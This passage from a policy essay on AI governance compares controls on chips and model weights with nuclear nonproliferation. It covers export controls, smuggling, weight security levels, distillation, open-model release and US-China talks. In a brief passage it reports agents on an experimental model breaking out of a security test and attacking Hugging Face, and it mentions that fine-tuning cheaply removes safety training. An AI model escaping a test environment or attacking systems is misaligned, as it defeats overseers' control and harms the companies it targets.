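A rule about chips is also easier to verify than a ban on military AI. If a treaty limits every training run to a certain size, inspectors need to know only how large a run is, not whether it is military or civilian. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly uses weight thresholds for an industry with many ordinary uses. Counting chips reveals the size and location of data centres, which may be sensitive, but governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures. As Baker points out, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

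The theory becomes much more persuasive when inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. Developers' methods and models are among the world's most valuable commercial secrets, and armies will not want foreigners near theirs. The proposed solution is a device that reports only whether the operator has kept the rules. Nuclear experts have developed a comparable device for warheads, called an information barrier, which confirms a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. If engineers can do the same for AI workloads, inspectors would learn little by accident and most of the "dead zone" argument would no longer hold. Until they do, the forecast is plausible for any treaty that requires more than counting chips.

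Even if a chip treaty were technically workable, governments might not want one. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. It found no comparable understanding about AI. China might likewise see a chip treaty as a way to preserve American dominance, since the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain.

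Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it provides concepts, lessons from past mistakes and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. This is a reasonable defence of historical research, but the standard is low. If similarities support the analogy and differences yield useful warnings, hardly any finding could count against it. Hatz also selected works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so the review cannot be used to estimate how many scholars think the comparison is bad. Policy requires a stricter test of whether a particular nuclear method, such as counting, would work on chips.

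### Export controls and smuggling

Governments have adopted none of these international schemes. The European Union's threshold relies on figures that developers report and no outside body checks. The main controls on chips are American export rules, which began in October 2022 with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The United States tightened them a year later, and the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some chip-making equipment.

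The rules have since changed with American politics. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a plan to limit chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The following month the Commerce Department began considering licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's newer, faster chips stayed off limits. Washington evidently did not regard the H200 as equivalent to fissile material, since no government would sell weapons-grade plutonium to a rival on these terms.

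Smugglers have moved chips on a scale with no nuclear parallel. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, enough for almost five training runs like the one above if the chips were H100s and someone could bring them together. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. The wide range in the estimate is a sign that chips are poorly tracked. A registry with location checks would narrow it, and would help most with chips that vanish after a legal sale to a third country.

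Ansari quotes an assessment that chip diversion has been relatively small. But even a small share of the millions of chips sold can give a smuggler's customer enough for serious work. Similarly, one bomb's worth of uranium is a minute fraction of the world's stock. Nuclear inspectors try to detect the loss of that amount within a month, but nobody has a comparable duty for chips.

Analysts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. One assessment that Ansari cites puts China generations behind in key areas such as printing the finest circuits, while another finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Neither shows how China would have done without the restrictions, which have given it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. A game-theoretic study in the same review found that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. If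 China succeeds in building its own supply chain, the chokepoint that makes chips resemble fissile material will weaken.

The United States uses its chip rules to hold back China, a rival that gains whenever someone evades them, rather than to stop terrorists. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s because, like the United States, it wanted to keep nuclear technology from spreading. China has no similar reason to enforce American chip rules, even if it fears AI in the hands of terrorists as much as the United States does.

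Identity checks on people who rent large amounts of compute would fit that shared fear better. Biden's 2023 order called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, much as DNA suppliers check who is ordering a suspicious sequence. Each government could impose such checks on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors. A customer refused by one company could still try another, at home or abroad, unless the companies shared warnings. The checks would also have to cover rentals far smaller than those needed for a frontier training run, because a terrorist group is much more likely to run someone else's model than to train its own.

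## Model weights as a copyable input

To run an AI model that somebody else trained, a group needs only enough chips and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights are a computer file, and copying the file leaves the owner's version intact.

### Copying a terabyte

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file then has 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte, and would fit on a portable drive. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves 1.25 gigabytes a second, because a byte is eight bits:

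**copying time = 10^12 bytes ÷ (1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 800 seconds**

The copy is complete in just over 13 minutes, although the training run may have kept tens of thousands of chips busy for months.

Copying a model's weights removes nothing, so the accounting formula that would show a 25 kg shortfall after a theft of 25 kg of uranium gives zero, as it did for the ten vials of bacteria. Weights are even easier to multiply than bacteria, because a stolen culture can die in transit and takes time and some skill to grow, whereas every copy of a file is identical to the original.

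Unlike pathogens, weights do not occur in nature, and a new frontier model starts out held by one company. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a developer can keep weights in one place and guard them. In this respect a new model is more like smallpox after eradication than like anthrax. But the smallpox laboratories use their virus only for a few approved experiments, while an AI company makes money by running the model for customers on many machines at once, so it cannot simply keep the weights in storage.

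### Served, stolen or released

How much control remains depends on what has happened to the weights.

| | Who can run the model | Can the developer refuse or monitor users? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Served online** | The developer and its chosen partners, for customers | Yes | Yes |
| **Stolen** | Also the thief, and anyone the thief supplies | Only its own customers | Not the stolen copies |
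| **Released openly** | Anyone with enough chips | No | No |

A company that serves a model online can refuse a request, close an account or tighten the safeguards when a new danger appears. This control is imperfect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's customisation service for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could change that service afterwards because it still held the weights.

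A developer whose model weights are stolen loses control of the stolen copy and may never learn of the theft. The damage depends on who took them. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the weights to itself, for the same reasons it would not give a weapon to terrorists, but a criminal might sell them or post them online.

Open release makes a model available to everyone at once. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's built-in safeguards within minutes.

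Because model weights can be copied, one leak is enough to make a model widely available. Suppose ten developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 5% chance each year of releasing it or losing it to someone who publishes it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one model becomes public in a given year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 30 developers, it is about 79%. The same calculation applies to uranium thefts, but a stolen kilogram can supply only one buyer.

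### Security levels for weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways an attacker might get the weights and defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs |
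| **2** | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| **3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **4** | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| **5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 3 matters most for keeping weights from terrorists, since few terrorist groups have better hackers than a large criminal syndicate. Levels 4 and 5 mainly guard against rival governments, although a model stolen by a government could leak again.

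The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, points out that AI companies do not publish a rating on this scale. Their public promises fall short of level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new protections should stop most non-state attackers, but it excluded sophisticated state attacks and some insiders from that claim. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Both statements are more than a year old, and the companies may have improved their security since. Level 5 still looks distant, because the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what a data centre would need to reach it, was only in its first revision in 2026.

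Companies can make large weight files harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was doing this on the systems that held its weights. At 10 megabits a second, the terabyte in the example would take more than nine days to copy instead of 13 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. This is the closest thing AI has to a radiation monitor at the gate of a nuclear site, but it works less well for small models, which copy faster.

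Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the methods for making them. RAND's 2026 report identified 44 ways this know-how could leak and noted that a brief conversation can convey some of it. One work that Hatz reviews notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and predicts that the key ideas about powerful AI will leak even under comparable security. Anyone with those ideas would still need chips and months of training, so stolen know-how is much less useful to a terrorist group than stolen weights.

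### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities as an ordinary customer. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This produces a new set of weights without the original weights leaving their owner's data centre.

On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation against American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government had probably known. China called the accusation "groundless".

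Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. In the same report, an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington and Chinese developers each have an interest in the explanation that gives their own side more credit.

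Guarding the weights could not have prevented whatever the six firms did. A developer has to recognise distillation among millions of legitimate requests, so the problem is one of checking customers, as it is for suppliers of synthetic DNA. The effects of distillation can also spread beyond the company that does it, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release many of their models openly.

### The lag between closed and open models

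In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that open-weight models were only months behind the most capable closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Its 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year.

These comparisons usually start from the day a company releases a model, so they leave out the time it spent testing the model in private. They also measure general ability, and an open model that matches a closed one on mathematics and programming can still be better or worse at helping with a weapon.

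Open models are also widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among AI systems, were Chinese and open-weight, according to *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall 2026). This ranking overstates their share of all AI use, since most people who use American chatbots never go through such a marketplace.

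A downloaded model still needs hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte model in the example would need at least 13 of them to load. A small group could rent that many, though cloud companies might catch the group through identity checks. But the hardware requirement falls quickly too. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months.

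A dangerous ability may reach well-equipped users within months of first appearing, and owners of ordinary computers a year or two later. Rules on renting chips could help during that year or two.

### Tests of help with biological weapons

Early in 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If open models trail by a year or less, some should have reached a similar level by 2026. This is inferred from general ability, and direct tests of open models have been more reassuring so far.

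OpenAI ran one such test before it released its open-weight models in August 2025. Its staff trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might. The copy did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what existing open models could do. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it at least tried to measure the worst case, which tests of an unaltered model do not measure.

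Active Site, a research group, tested people instead. In the summer of 2025 it asked 153 novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resembled work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The trial suggests that in mid-2025 laboratory skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners, but it is weak evidence about trained biologists.

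AI has improved a great deal since those tests, and none of them covered the open models of late 2026, so their results are best read as a lower limit on what such models can now do. Open release is awkward for policy because a reassuring test result has to remain correct indefinitely. If researchers later find a way to get more capability out of a released model, its developer can no longer respond.

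### The dispute over non-proliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects, also want to permanently keep dangerous models from terrorists. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, summarises that part of their plan as three measures: governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and technical safeguards would make those models less helpful to an attacker.

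Toner agrees that terrorists may use such models and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she objects that governments would have to keep denying terrorists one particular ability while its cost fell. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

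Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first sign that AI will have a dangerous ability and the day that ability is widely available. Governments could use this time to help power and water companies improve their computer security, expand disease monitoring and vaccine production, and screen DNA orders. She supports temporary limits on access because they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting because it lets the work start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm once an ability has spread to a given extent.

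Toner does not promise that this will work, since the buffers may be too short if several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also excludes the risk that people lose control of AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt to it in time.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to the powers that non-proliferation would require. Governments would have to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps limit where AI researchers can travel. They recall that in the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals would use it, but later gave up. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also think a policy that depends on a single chokepoint is brittle, because one discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat it.

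The encryption example has limits because the spread of encryption made police work harder but could not help anyone start an epidemic. Kapoor and Narayanan also write that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear system every few years. Governments did have to repair it, though, notably after inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment programme. The main weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's own plan, which they admit, is that better defences require many agencies, hospitals and companies to work together, and they say the US government is bad at organising this.

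Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that the spread of open models is useful as well as hard to stop. Only 39 countries host public cloud centres, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing performance. For most other countries, downloading a model is the only practical way to run capable AI without depending on a foreign company. He expects that if one government restricts open models, users will turn to unapproved tools and foreign suppliers, where nobody can monitor them. He would leave the weights open and put the checks in the chips that run them, under an international body similar to the IAEA.

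His evidence for this displacement is indirect. He points to chip smuggling and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. Neither involved a restriction on weights, and employees' use of a convenient chatbot is weak evidence of how terrorists would behave. The on-chip checks he relies on still need research, as Ansari found, and millions of existing chips would run a downloaded model without such checks.

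Supporters of open models gained a better example in the summer of 2026, when agents running on an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model without another company's restrictions. But vetted access to a closed model might have worked just as well, and Hall reports that some companies already offer this to security researchers. Hugging Face also has a business interest in openness.

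The two sides disagree less about immediate steps than their language suggests. Toner welcomes the current delay between closed models and their open equivalents, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing before release could give defenders time. They disagree with Hendrycks and his co-authors about whether a government should forbid the open release of a dangerous model, and for how long.

The value of delaying open models should depend on how long defences take to put in place. In computer security, defenders can sometimes repair a weakness within days of finding it, so a delay of a few months is valuable. Defences in biology take longer. The new American rule on screening DNA orders, for example, takes eleven months to come fully into effect. If open models are a few months behind closed ones, an ability that appears in a closed model today could be freely available before that rule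 is fully in force. This supports Toner's call to start early. It also makes a longer delay worth more in biology than critics of non-proliferation usually allow, even if the delay cannot last.

### What governments have agreed

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The newsletter aisafetychina noted that the Chinese announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover.

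The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of trade talks (Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding verification later (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Poorer countries say much the same about export refusals under the Biological Weapons Convention.

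Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement on 26 September. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a criminal's attack for the other's, but it would not keep criminals from obtaining a model. Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have also been unreliable. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

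When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers the two countries' military use of AI but does not address terrorists' access to it.

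None of these agreements restricts weights. The nearest attempt was US President Biden's abandoned plan for chip exports, which would also have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad but exempted open-weight models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against theft and assess their risks, but it does not ban open release. China encourages its companies to publish their models, and in July 2026 it launched an organisation of 29 countries that promotes sharing AI with the developing world.

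The American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful model, but China would lose more from restrictions on releasing weights. The leading American companies sell access to closed models, so a ban on open release would hurt their competitors. Chinese companies have won users all over the world by giving their models away, and they would lose that advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the great powers because it let them keep their own weapons.

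Scholars from the two countries have looked for less demanding measures. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan suggests common safeguards, so that a terrorist refused by one country's models cannot turn to the other's, and sharing information about people who have tried to misuse AI. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, thinks the nuclear approach of limiting quantities and controlling materials will not work for AI, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations. Common safeguards would work for models that companies serve online, but would do little for open models because users can remove the safeguards.

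Testing before release is more promising for open models, because it is the developer's last chance to withhold the weights. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. Neither government has said that a developer whose model fails such a test would have to withhold it.
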